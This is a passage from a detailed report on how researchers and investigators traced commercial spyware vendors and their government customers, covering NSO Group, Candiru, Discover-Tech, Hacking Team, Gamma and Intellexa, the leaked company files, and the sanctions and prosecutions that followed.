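*Hide and Seek* covers the two years after the Mansoor report. NSO reportedly told business associates that the exposure disrupted its work for about 30 minutes. In its scans, Citizen Lab found about seven operators online a month after the report and 14 after two months. By August 2018, the researchers had found 1,091 internet addresses and 1,014 domain names that matched their fingerprint. They sorted most of these into 36 groups using a technique they call Athena, which they have not published in detail. They believe each group represents one customer, but some may be systems NSO used for demonstrations or testing.

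Researchers next had to find out where each customer's targets were. Before a phone can contact a domain, it has to look up the domain's numerical address, normally on a server belonging to its internet provider. The server stores the answer for a short time, often a few minutes, in case another device needs it. Researchers can ask the server to return only answers it has already stored. If it has the address of a Pegasus domain, a device on that provider's network has probably looked it up recently.

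Citizen Lab ran these queries through about 38,000 openly accessible machines around the world, excluding mainland China. The researchers' own queries could put an address into storage and look like an infection, so they spent 24 hours looking up 50 random names that nobody else would have used, treated every hit as false, and tightened their filters until no hits remained.

A stored address could also come from another researcher or from a target who had only opened a link. Citizen Lab therefore counted a suspected infection only if a network had looked up both of the domains that Citizen Lab thought controlled a customer's infected phones. It identified these pairs during a staged shutdown of Pegasus servers in August 2018, when most customers' last two domains stayed online longer than the rest. It was reasonable to infer from this that the pairs controlled infected phones, but the shutdown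 didn't prove it. Such strict filters will also have discarded some real infections.

Citizen Lab found suspected infections in 45 countries. It attributes these to 33 of the 36 operators, but its tables list suspected infections for only 27. Three of the other nine had shut down before the queries began, so 33 may be the number of operators it could still test. The discrepancy doesn't affect the country total.

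For each operator, the researchers also looked for a country that its domain names seemed designed to appeal to. Four of their results show how differently the two kinds of evidence can turn out:

| Citizen Lab's name for the operator | Country suggested by domain names | Suspected infections |
|---|---|---|
| 5LATS | Latvia | Latvia |
| KINGDOM | Saudi Arabia | 12 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Canada and the UK |
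| BLACKBIRD | None | Nine countries, including Greece, Yemen and the United States |
| MACAW | Honduras | None |

KINGDOM had targeted an Amnesty employee and a Saudi activist abroad, which was further evidence of a Saudi customer. BLACKBIRD's customer could be almost anyone. The apparent location of an infection can also be wrong, since a VPN or satellite connection can make a phone appear to be in another country.

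NSO said the list of countries was inaccurate because it didn't operate in many of them. Citizen Lab replied that the list showed where the infections seemed to be, and that at least ten operators appeared to be spying across borders. A country could therefore be on the list without being a customer. NSO also said Pegasus was designed not to work in the United States, but in 2016 Citizen Lab had infected its own test phone there with the link sent to Mansoor. The mobile security company Lookout told Vice that it couldn't confirm every country on the list but had detected more than 100 Pegasus infections, which supports the general picture of widespread use.

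### Candiru and the certificate

A mistake by Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, gave researchers their first clue. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) reports that they found a self-signed certificate, one that no recognised authority has vouched for, in Censys's records. It contained an email address at a domain called candirusecurity. Someone had registered a website in 2015 using another address at that domain and a phone number that a business directory listed as Candiru's fax number.

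Six internet addresses had presented the certificate. Four of them later presented a different one with unusual technical features, and the researchers found 42 certificates by searching for those features. Some of the servers that used these had also used certificates with made-up company names in a particular format. A search for that format returned 572 matches, and the researchers kept the 542 whose names included a surname from the word list of a program that generates fake data. Using two more fingerprints, which they have kept secret, they eventually found 764 domain names.

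Citizen Lab has "moderate-high confidence" that Candiru and its customers used these domains. The caution makes sense because each search depended on the one before, so an early error could have brought in a group of unrelated servers. Google's research provided a useful outside check. It had separately identified nine websites that attackers used to exploit flaws in its Chrome browser, and eight of them pointed to addresses that matched one of Citizen Lab's secret fingerprints.

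Many of the domains imitated real organisations, including Amnesty International, the Black Lives Matter movement, CNN and the United Nations. Censys describes all of the more than 750 sites as impersonations, but Citizen Lab doesn't. One resembled the site of a campaign about the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. These names suggest whom an operator hoped to attract. Citizen Lab says they probably indicate the targets' countries, and not necessarily the operators'. It separately concluded from its scan data that customers were running Candiru systems from Saudi Arabia, Israel, the UAE, Hungary and Indonesia, among other places.

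After finding the servers, Citizen Lab used traffic records from Team Cymru, a company that collects data on internet connections, to identify a computer that appeared to be infected. Its owner, a politically active person in Western Europe, let the researchers copy the hard drive, and they extracted Candiru's spyware from it. Microsoft then found at least 100 victims and two previously unknown Windows flaws that the spyware exploited.

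### Discover-Tech and the advertisements

In October 2026, Citizen Lab linked Candiru to a new way of reaching its targets through online ads. When an app or website has space for an ad, an automated auction sends potential buyers information about the user's device, sometimes including its precise location. A buyer can use this information to bid to show an ad to one particular person. The winning ad may contain code that runs as soon as the ad appears on the screen.

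Discover-Tech, an Israeli company, presented itself as an ordinary buyer in these auctions. According to *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026), the company's advertisements contacted its own server, which decided whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers got an empty response. The advertising companies that carried the advertisements therefore never handled the malicious code, which made the attacks hard for them to notice.

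Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, separates what the researchers documented from what they inferred. Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, had given them its network logs, which repeatedly showed a device contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a Candiru server that checks possible targets, and then one that controls infections. The researchers also recovered a Windows file from an Al Jazeera device. The file contained the addresses of control servers that matched their Candiru fingerprint.

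The rest of the evidence was exposed by Discover-Tech's poor security. The company had published the code of Controlium, its platform for spyware companies, on the login page, and had left nearly four billion auction records in open databases. Kaňuchová reports that it bid on about 3.77 billion advertising slots between March and June 2026 and won roughly 442 million. These figures show how far its advertisements could reach, but they cover a later period than the attacks on Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025. The link between the advertisements and the infections therefore seems to rest mainly on the logs and the recovered file. According to Rijo, it is an inference that Discover-Tech existed mainly to serve spyware vendors, and that particular Controlium users were Candiru or other companies.

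Press reports disagree about whether at least 45 Al Jazeera devices were infected or only targeted. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, writes that the advertisements infected devices used by at least 45 journalists. A CBC News report quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026) also describes 45 devices as infected. Kaňuchová and the Committee to Protect Journalists, in *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026), describe the 45 as targeted, and EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) adds that the number is not a count of confirmed infections.

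Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* concludes with high confidence that devices at Al Jazeera were "targeted and infected". That wording establishes that some infections succeeded but not that all did, so the safest description is that attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected an uncertain number of them.

The same distinction applies to the other organisations in the case. Confiant, an advertising security company that ran a parallel investigation, found evidence that the advertisements had appeared on networks of the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court, among others. Smalley notes that the researchers did not say how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised. Identifying Candiru also does not identify its customer, and *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung* (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2026) describes the people who attacked Al Jazeera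 as unknown.

### Company records

Servers reveal little about who owns a vendor, so investigators also use company registers. Candiru registered five names between 2014 and 2020, most recently Saito Tech. Citizen Lab could follow the company through Israel's register because all five names appeared under one company number. A filing from February 2021 listed the largest shareholders as Candiru's two founders and Isaac Zack, reportedly an early investor in NSO Group. The next largest included a car distributor, which had a seat on the board.

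Ownership records can make weak connections look stronger than they are. Another Candiru shareholder was a private equity firm in Malta whose owner reportedly helped run a Gulf investment fund, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund reportedly held 12 per cent of that fund. Citizen Lab notes the financial link but says that no information on customers in Qatar had emerged, so the link alone does not show that Qatar bought Candiru's spyware.

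Directors can be more informative. From 2020 to 2025, Discover-Tech's board included a co-founder of Circles, a surveillance firm with close ties to NSO. That would be an odd choice for an ordinary advertising business, so it supports the technical evidence. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* also uses corporate records to show that the founder of Cobwebs Technologies, the company behind the phone-tracking system Webloc, held an indirect interest in the spyware vendor Quadream.

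In 2024, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, combined information of this kind in a map of the whole market. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) shows the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. The total far exceeds the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta counted because it also includes investors, holding companies, suppliers and individuals. A map like this can show that a newly registered company has the same owners as one that already has a bad reputation, but not whom either company sells to.

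Some registers also reveal little. In December 2024, the shares of Paragon Solutions' Israeli company moved to a Delaware firm that had been registered two months earlier. Citizen Lab found the transfer in corporate records, but the Delaware firm's shareholders are not public. Researchers had to rely on press reports that an American private equity firm was behind the purchase.

Lawsuits occasionally reveal information missing from registers. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2025), citing a former Candiru employee's court filings, reports that the vendor grew from 12 employees in 2015 to 70 in 2018 and had government contracts in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America. It puts Candiru's 2016 revenue at $10 million. Citizen Lab, describing what appears to be the same lawsuit, reports sales of nearly $30 million within two years of the company's founding in 2014. The discrepancy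 is a reason to read the filings before relying on either figure.

### Customs, procurement and licence records

Customs records may list the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods, but they are useful only if a vendor ships servers or other equipment. Procurement notices can name a supplier and a government buyer. Police forces publish them more often than intelligence agencies do. A notice may also describe the purchase so vaguely that only someone who already knows the product would recognise it.

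Freedom-of-information requests can produce records that governments don't publish on their own. Black & White Path's *How a Global Ad System Turns Everyday Ads into Government Surveillance* reports that Citizen Lab made 96 of these requests in its Webloc investigation and also used procurement records and leaked documents. Webloc tracks phones through advertising data without infecting them, but identifying its customers is similar to identifying spyware customers. Citizen Lab found servers in many countries and says it doesn't know whether their locations correspond to customers. Official records can settle whether an agency is a customer if the agency has to answer requests. But many spyware customers are in countries without a freedom-of-information law or are services exempt from one.

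An export licence obtained in this way can be the best evidence that a government approved a sale, but the released version may give only a destination and a category that also covers penetration testing tools. Citizen Lab describes licensing in Israel, where many of the best-known vendors are based, as almost entirely opaque.

### Naming a customer

Servers and company records, like traces on a phone, usually identify the seller more clearly than the customer. To name a customer, investigators have to combine several clues, because each one alone has other explanations. The case for a Saudi customer, for example, is stronger if the suspected customer's network ends in Saudi Arabia, its targets are Saudi dissidents and its fake websites concern Saudi politics. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* notes that an operator linked to Vietnam reportedly used Predator against EU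 officials, whose location alone would have suggested a European government.

Even a proven customer may not have a current contract. Recorded Future mentions statements by the head of Memento Labs, another spyware vendor, that a client had reportedly kept using products it should have retired. An active server therefore doesn't prove that the vendor still supports the customer or that a government recently approved the sale.

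Researchers also cannot tell from a server whether the vendor had an export licence. In 2018, shortly before Citizen Lab published its Pegasus map, NSO co-founder Shalev Hulio wrote that the company complied strictly with export control laws. Citizen Lab replied that its research did not address what NSO said to the authorities about export compliance.

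## What leaked company files revealed

Vendors hold the records that would settle most questions about who bought their spyware and under what licence. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of these records, stolen from the Italian company Hacking Team. Citizen Lab had mapped the company's suspected customers the year before, and UN investigators had spent more than a year asking the company about one of them, Sudan. Outsiders could then check Citizen Lab's map and compare Hacking Team's statements to the UN with its invoices.

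### The UN inquiry into Sudan

The UN Security Council has had an arms embargo on Darfur, in western Sudan, since 2004. A Panel of Experts investigates possible violations and reports to the Council, but it can't search a company's offices. In February 2014 Privacy International, a campaign group in London, told the Panel about Citizen Lab's map and the suspected Hacking Team server in Sudan.

According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan* (2016), the Panel wrote to Hacking Team on 4 June and 5 August 2014, and the company ignored both letters. The Panel then asked Italy's mission to the UN for help. On 16 January 2015, the mission passed on a reply in which Hacking Team said that it did not consider its spyware, Remote Control System, to be a weapon and that it had no current business relationship with anyone in Sudan.

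The Panel noticed the word "currently" and asked a week later about past business. On 13 March the company repeated that it had no business relations with Sudan. The Panel asked again on 18 March and 14 May, and reported receiving no response. Motherboard, a technology news site, later found letters from this period in the leaked files. In February, chief executive David Vincenzetti had called each further request a violation of commercial confidentiality, and in April he complained that the inquiry was damaging the company's reputation.

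### Italy stops the exports, then licenses them

Privacy International also wrote to the Italian government in March 2014. The EU had not yet added the 2013 Wassenaar entry on intrusion software to its own control list, so Hacking Team didn't need a licence for ordinary exports. The group asked the ministry responsible for exports to use a "catch-all" provision, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item.

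The Intercept (2015), an American news site that analysed the leaked emails, reported that the ministry abruptly froze all the company's exports that autumn, citing information that they might be used for internal repression. Vincenzetti warned a colleague that Hacking Team had about €2 million and was spending €500,000 a month. The company asked its contacts in government to intervene, including the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) and the prime minister's office, both of which were its customers. The ministry lifted the freeze in November.

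The two sides then negotiated a global licence, which allows a company to export to a list of countries without seeking approval for each sale. The talks initially concerned members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the licence the ministry granted on 3 April 2015 covered 46 destinations, most of them non-members. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists all 46, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. An advisory committee had found the list "consistent with the public interest at that time", but the ministry did not publish its criteria. Within about six months, the ministry had gone from blocking the company's exports over human rights to approving them in advance for several governments with records of serious abuse.

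### The files of July 2015

On 5 July 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher took over Hacking Team's Twitter account and posted a link to the company's emails, contracts, invoices and source code.

The leaked files made Hacking Team's sale to Sudan easy to reconstruct. The Daily Dot reported from them that the company made an offer to Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service on 1 June 2012, and ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* dates the contract to 29 June. Invoice 116/12, dated 5 September, was for the second of two payments of €480,000. The Panel gives the same sums in dollars. In January 2014, an engineer training the Sudanese officers complained that 90 per cent of them struggled even to type a username. The company cut off their service on 24 November 2014.

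Hacking Team's statement to the UN in January 2015 was probably true in the narrowest sense, because the company had stopped serving Sudan less than eight weeks earlier. But Sudan's status inside the company was vague. Giancarlo Russo, the chief operating officer, described Sudan in November 2014 as "unofficially suspended, on-hold", and a customer list marked it "not officially supported" rather than expired.

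It is less clear why the company stopped. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* credits the UN inquiry. Russo's email mentions talks with the Italian ministry, in which Sudan was the most sensitive country. Both explanations may be right, and in both cases Citizen Lab's evidence helped start the pressure.

The emails also show that Hacking Team wanted to avoid being named as a result of its correspondence with the Panel. "We absolutely need to avoid being mentioned in these documents," Russo wrote. A lawyer advising the company suggested arguing that a firm selling sandwiches to Sudan would break no law, and that Hacking Team should be treated the same way.

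After the leak, the Panel asked Hacking Team to confirm what the files showed. On 14 August, the company replied that it could give no exact answer about its dealings with the Sudanese service or about whether the published invoices were authentic. Yet in a public statement defending its record, Hacking Team referred to "the company's only sale to Sudan in 2012", which confirms the sale without relying on the stolen invoices.

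The leak had no immediate effect on the export licence. Privacy International wrote to the ministry again and received no reply. In spring 2016, the ministry revoked the global licence two years early, saying only that it was no longer in the public interest. By then Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, had been tortured and killed in Egypt, which was both a Hacking Team customer and a country on the licence. An Italian journalist suggested that the diplomatic crisis over his death was part of the reason for the revocation. The revocation also came about nine months after the leak, which makes it hard to credit the leak alone. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU and could apply for a separate licence for each sale elsewhere.

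### Checking the 2014 map

Researchers who trace spyware from outside rarely find out how often they are wrong. In this case they could compare Citizen Lab's 21 suspected governments with Hacking Team's own customer records. The Intercept's *Hacking Team Emails Expose Proposed Death Squad Deal, Secret U.K. Sales Push* (2015) lists the 35 countries that had brought in the most sales. Comparing the two lists, and taking the year of each country's first purchase from the leaked records, gives this result:

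| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| On the map and in the files (21) | Azerbaijan, Colombia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Hungary, Italy, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Panama, Poland, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sudan, Thailand, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan |
| Missed, although the country first bought before 2014 (10) | Bahrain, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Ecuador, Luxembourg, Mongolia, Russia, Singapore, Spain, United States |
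| Missed, but the country first bought in 2014 (4) | Chile, Honduras, Switzerland, Vietnam |
| On the map but not in the files (0) | None |

The leaked files confirmed every customer country that Citizen Lab had suspected, including the three where it had not traced an endpoint. Citizen Lab (2015) announced this result, and Privacy International, which had used Citizen Lab's map in its campaigning, agreed. Both organizations had a stake in the result, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the published lists.

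The purchase dates also fit Citizen Lab's scans. Azerbaijan, Colombia and Thailand first bought the spyware in 2013, and their endpoints first appeared in scans from June and October of that year. Sudan's endpoint appeared in December 2012, three months after the second invoice.

Getting all 21 countries right is good evidence that false accusations were uncommon, but it does not rule them out. A method that wrongly named a country 13 per cent of the time would still get all 21 right about once in 20 attempts.

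The map was much more accurate than complete. It showed 21 of the 35 countries, or 60 per cent. Leaving out the four that first bought in 2014, when the research was almost finished, raises the figure to 21 out of 31, about two-thirds. The missing countries included the United States and Singapore, both among the company's ten largest markets by sales. Other counts of customer countries are higher. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* gives a total of at least 45, in which case Citizen Lab had found fewer than half.

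The files also support one of the map's main assumptions, that a chain of servers usually ends in the customer's own country. Security Affairs' *Deep dive into attribution trove of Hacking Team* lists collection servers for several customers, all in the customer's own country. The Colombian server was in the same small range of addresses as Citizen Lab's endpoint. The ranges listed for Italy, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Morocco don't match any on Citizen Lab's list, even though the map correctly included those countries. Customers may have moved their servers or run several at once. Either way, the scans captured only part of each country's system.

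Identifying a country as a customer also revealed little about how many of its agencies were using the spyware. AS/COA's *Hacking Team's Reach in the Americas* counts 14 federal and state contracts in Mexico, worth $5.8 million. Three agencies in Morocco had bought the spyware.

This check applies to one vendor and one method, so it can't tell anyone how accurate Citizen Lab's later map of Pegasus infections was.

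### What the emails showed about abuse

Citizen Lab had also accused governments of specific attacks, and the emails confirmed some of those accusations in unusual detail. In 2014 Citizen Lab reported that Ethiopia had used Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at ESAT, a television network run largely by Ethiopians abroad. The government, through a spokesperson, denied that it used any such product. In March 2015 Citizen Lab reported another attempt, against Neamin Zeleke, ESAT's managing director.

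Hacking Team's staff did not dispute the finding among themselves. A senior technician complained that the Ethiopians had given themselves away by reusing an email address from an earlier attack. The company suspended the account and asked its contact at Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency for an explanation. The agency replied that it regarded Zeleke as a leader of a terrorist organisation, not as a journalist. This amounted to admitting the attack and defending it as justified. Investigators almost never obtain such an admission by examining a phone or a server.

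Russo concluded that the Ethiopians seemed to be complying with their own law. The head of operations, Daniele Milan, wanted to close the account because their "reckless and clumsy" work had exposed the product, but acknowledged that "700k is a relevant sum". The company seems to have objected to the attack on Zeleke mainly because Citizen Lab had noticed it. In May it offered Ethiopia a new contract with more training and supervision, which one executive thought could add hundreds of thousands of euros to the bill.

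The emails are just as damaging to Hacking Team's public denials in the Emirati case. After researchers found its spyware on an activist's computer there in 2012, a spokesman looked for another product with the initials RCS that could be blamed instead. Meanwhile, a developer acknowledged internally that the spyware had come from one of the company's old demonstration servers.

Investigators also learned about middlemen whom no scan could have revealed. Hacking Team had said it didn't sell through independent agents. But it sold to Morocco through a company in the United Arab Emirates, and OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked* cites a report that Azerbaijan's defence ministry bought its licence through an intermediary in California. In both cases, a search for direct payments or shipments from Italy could have missed the sale.

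### Which sales broke a rule

In *Open letter to Hacking Team*, sent four months before the leak, Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, asked the company how many export authorisations it had requested and which countries were off limits. He noted that it had not answered his previous letter either. The leaked files make it possible to sort most of the sales, and they contain less evidence of illegal exporting than the customer list might suggest.

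All 35 countries made their first purchase before 31 December 2014, when the EU's control on intrusion software took effect. Until the ministry used its catch-all power that autumn, Hacking Team generally didn't need a licence unless an embargo applied. Twice a year, a law firm reviewed where the company could sell. In 2013 it found no fixed restriction on exports to Bahrain, but warned that the EU and human rights groups had criticised the government's conduct. Bahrain's defence ministry bought the spyware that year. The sale was apparently legal, though it looks indefensible on human rights grounds.

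From April 2015, the global licence covered most of the company's continuing business. Seven of the 35 countries were in the EU, where the company needed no licence, and another 25 were on the ministry's list. The remaining three were Panama, whose contract was no longer active, and Russia and Sudan, which the company listed as not officially supported. Longer lists drawn from the files also include Uganda, with a first sale in 2015. Uganda was not on the licence, so an export there would have needed separate approval. But several of the 2015 entries show no revenue, so they may not all have been completed sales.

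The three months between the new EU control and the global licence are harder to assess. In February 2015 Hacking Team said it planned to request export authorisations, according to the digital rights group EFF. Any controlled software it sent to customers outside the EU before April would have needed an individual licence. Neither The Intercept nor Privacy International reported finding an unlicensed shipment from that period.

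Hacking Team's sales to Russia may have breached EU sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Policy Implications of Hacking the Hacking Team* describes the Russian customer as a state-owned manufacturer of military radar. The manufacturer first bought the spyware in 2012, two years before the EU imposed sanctions over Ukraine, so a breach would depend on what Hacking Team supplied after they took effect. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought the company appeared to have breached them. Her questions to the European Commission, which Motherboard published, included whether Italy had authorised any exports to Russia or Sudan.

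Sudan is the most serious case, and it depends on whether spyware counts as military equipment. The UN embargo covered only Darfur, so a government could export military equipment to Khartoum if it first obtained an end-user document promising that nobody would use it in Darfur. The Panel found that Remote Control System was military equipment because Sudan could use it to gather intelligence for operations in Darfur. If so, Italy broke the rules in 2012 by failing to ensure that the document was in place.

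Hacking Team replied that nobody had classified its product as a weapon, or even as a dual-use item, when it made the sale. The Panel answered that EU law already defined dual-use items broadly enough to include software with both civil and military uses. That argument is not strong on its own, because an item can fit the definition without being on the list of goods that need a licence. Privacy International also noted that EU countries generally understood their own embargo, which covered all of Sudan, to apply to items on the EU's common military list, which didn't include spyware. However, an exporter who suspected that an unlisted dual-use item would have a military use in an embargoed country had to tell its government.

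The Panel's case also rested on what the software could do. Its findings on the company don't include an attack on anyone in Darfur, and it accepted that the laws of war allow spying on an adversary. In March 2015 the Panel had written that the spyware "may potentially" be covered by the embargo, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought left the question open. The Panel was firmer in its final report but still asked the Security Council to decide. In October 2015 a speaker in a European Parliament (2015) debate was still asking the Commission whether the embargo applied to systems like Hacking Team's.

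The Panel was much more definite about the company's conduct during the inquiry. It found that Hacking Team had "certainly" obstructed its work, a word it used only for probabilities above 99 per cent. The resolution renewing the Panel's mandate required cooperation, so the obstruction was itself a failure to comply. The leak considerably strengthened the finding of obstruction. Without the leaked invoice and emails, Hacking Team could have kept saying, more or less truthfully, that it had no business in Sudan.

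### The Gamma, Pegasus and Intellexa leaks

Phineas Fisher had already broken into Gamma International, the Anglo-German vendor of FinFisher, and published about 40 gigabytes of its files in August 2014. Some evidence of Gamma's sales had emerged in 2011, when Egyptians who entered the offices of the secret police after the fall of President Hosni Mubarak found paperwork for a FinFisher licence costing €287,000.

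The Gamma files revealed more because they helped identify targets. After researchers found FinFisher in emails sent to Bahraini activists in 2012, Gamma suggested that somebody might have stolen a demonstration copy. But the leaked files contained requests for technical help from a customer in Bahrain, along with records of computers the customer had infected. Bahrain Watch, a research and advocacy group, counted 77 computers and identified lawyers and opposition politicians among their owners. Such information normally stays with the customer, but this customer had sent it to Gamma's support staff.

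The Pegasus Project's journalists had a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, but no contracts or invoices to explain it, and they did not disclose where it came from. They concluded that NSO Group's customers had selected the numbers for possible surveillance. *Disrupting Digital Authoritarians* (Papademetriou, 2023) describes a collaboration of more than 80 journalists at 17 media organisations, who identified at least 180 journalists on the list. More than 15,000 of the numbers were Mexican. The list also included numbers belonging to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and 13 other heads of state.

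NSO denied that this was a list of Pegasus targets, said the figure of 50,000 was exaggerated, and suggested the phone numbers might have come from a service that anyone can use to check whether a phone is connected to a network. The journalists therefore needed evidence from the phones. Amnesty's Security Lab examined 67 of them and found signs of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 had been infected and 14 showed only an attempted infection. The tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

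On some phones, the first traces of an attack appeared within seconds of the time recorded beside the number on the list. This is hard to reconcile with NSO's explanation, because an unrelated directory of phone numbers would not keep matching the start of Pegasus attacks so closely.

However, Amnesty did not choose the phones at random, so the 55 per cent rate can't be applied to all 50,000 numbers on the list. It could test a phone only if the journalists had identified the owner and the owner agreed to take part. Later accounts have also overstated the extent of independent checking. Papademetriou writes that Citizen Lab verified Pegasus on "these devices", meaning all 37, but Citizen Lab's review had confirmed infections in four phone backups. Unless the phone has been examined, a number on the list is evidence only that somebody was interested in that person.

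In December 2025 the Greek outlet Inside Story, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on internal files from Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware. Amnesty's Security Lab analysed the technical material. In a leaked training video, Intellexa staff used TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to customers' Predator systems, apparently including some in live use.

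Spyware vendors have often defended themselves by saying that they don't operate their products and can't see whom their customers target. Hacking Team's spokesman made a similar argument about the attacks on the Ethiopian journalists. The Intellexa video suggests that at least one vendor's staff could view customers' operations, which would make it much harder for the vendor to claim it knew nothing about abuse. But the video shows only the access Intellexa had at the time of the recording, not whether staff regularly looked at targets or still had that access in 2025.

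The files also described Aladdin, a system for infecting phones through online advertisements, the same route as in the Discover-Tech case.

### Leaks as evidence

A leak can reveal details that scans and phone examinations usually don't, such as which agency signed the contract, the price, who the intermediary was and what the staff knew. But investigators can't control when a leak happens. The Panel gave Hacking Team until 30 June 2015 to answer its last letter, and the files appeared five days after that deadline, in time for the final report. If the files had leaked a year later, the Panel would probably have had to report Citizen Lab's suspicion alongside the company's evasive denials.

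Chance also determines which vendors come under scrutiny. The same politically motivated hacker leaked both the Gamma and the Hacking Team files. Those two companies are unusually well documented because one person chose them and their security failed, so their records may not be typical of the industry. A government's absence from the files also doesn't show that it avoided spyware. EFF points out that countries missing from Hacking Team's customer list may have used other tools.

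Thieves and insiders who leak files can omit, alter or forge documents. Soon after the Hacking Team leak, an employee claimed that the archive contained false information. But other evidence supported the important documents. The customers in the files matched Citizen Lab's map, a separate source told Motherboard that Sudan had been a client, and the company eventually acknowledged selling to Sudan. Investigators can sometimes also check the digital signature that a mail server adds to an outgoing message to see whether the text has changed since.

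Authentic documents are still easy to misread. The Daily Dot gave the price of the Sudanese system as €480,000, but that was only one of two payments. One leaked spreadsheet lists 240 total targets for Sudan, which could mean 240 people under surveillance or the maximum the licence allowed.

Publishing everything can also cause harm. *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, estimates that the leak exposed about 80 per cent of the spyware's source code. The files included a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, then installed on computers around the world. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, three days after the leak, but until then any criminal could copy the attack. Hacking Team asked all its customers to stop using the spyware, which will have interrupted legitimate police investigations as well as abusive ones.

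A journalist could have proved the sale to Sudan by publishing only the invoice and the emails, without any of that code. The Pegasus Project's partners took that more cautious approach and kept the full list of numbers private. This protected the people on it but also prevented outsiders from testing NSO's claims about the list.

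## What happened after spyware sales and abuses were exposed

Citizen Lab can publish a finding, but only a ministry, prosecutor or court can revoke a licence, fine a vendor or put anyone on trial, and each needs different proof. The US government can blacklist a foreign company without a judge's approval, while a prosecutor has to show that a particular person broke a particular law. Most action since 2021 has been against companies that sell spyware, and the officials who choose whom to spy on have largely escaped it.

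### American blacklisting and sanctions

On 3 November 2021 the US Department of Commerce added NSO Group and Candiru to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign companies. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a note in the American Journal of International Law, explains that anyone who wants to send either company an item covered by US export controls needs a licence, which the department refuses by default. The listing makes it harder for the two companies to obtain American hardware and software, but it doesn't stop them selling spyware or governments buying it.

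The department said it had evidence that both companies supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Much of this was already public. Citizen Lab had reported the attack on Ahmed Mansoor in 2016, The New York Times had reported attacks on Mexican lawyers and journalists in 2017, and the Pegasus Project had begun publishing in July 2021. But the mention of embassy workers suggests that the government also had its own information, because the press first reported Pegasus attacks on US embassy staff in Uganda a month after the listing. The published findings probably contributed to the listing, though nobody outside the government can say how much.

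Israel had stronger power over NSO, which needs its permission to export. Its defence ministry had said it would revoke licences if companies broke their terms, especially by violating human rights. Yet the journal's note cites a New York Times report that Israel issued new licences for exports to Saudi Arabia, including one to NSO, after Pegasus's role in the murder of Jamal Khashoggi came to light. The United States reportedly gave the ministry less than an hour's notice of the blacklisting, and Israeli officials were furious. NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

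The US Treasury used financial sanctions against Intellexa, the vendor of Predator. Such sanctions cut people and companies off from American banks and business partners. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned several people and companies, including Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies, and Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, who were also linked to the group. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that the Treasury has since lifted the sanctions on all three. The Treasury told Reuters that it was responding to a petition and that each of them had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. Officials can impose sanctions faster than a prosecutor can win a conviction, but they can also lift them without a trial.

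### FinFisher's missing licence

Outsiders usually cannot see licensing records, but German campaigners found a way around this in the case of FinFisher, the Munich maker of FinSpy. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy appeared on a fake campaign website for the Turkish opposition, disguised as an app for protesters. German companies had needed a licence to export such software outside the EU since 2015. In June 2019, the German government confirmed in answer to questions from members of parliament that it had issued no licences for intrusion software since the requirement began.

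Technical analysis showed that the samples found in Turkey came from a version of FinSpy produced after the requirement took effect. If the software was that recent and Germany had licensed no exports, FinFisher had probably sent it to Turkey illegally. The German civil liberties group GFF filed a criminal complaint on this basis in July 2019, together with Reporters Without Borders, the news site netzpolitik.org and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). GFF describes the complaint in *Illegal Spyware Exports*.

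The complaint did not establish how the software had reached Turkey, but Munich's prosecutors had the powers to find out. In October 2020 they had FinFisher's offices and the managing directors' homes searched. According to ECCHR, the searches extended to Romania, where some of the developers worked.

The prosecutors' eventual case went well beyond the samples. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023), they alleged that managers had decided to keep serving customers outside the EU without a licence, while arranging the paperwork so that the Munich companies appeared to have stopped. They also identified a 2015 contract with Turkey worth about $5 million.

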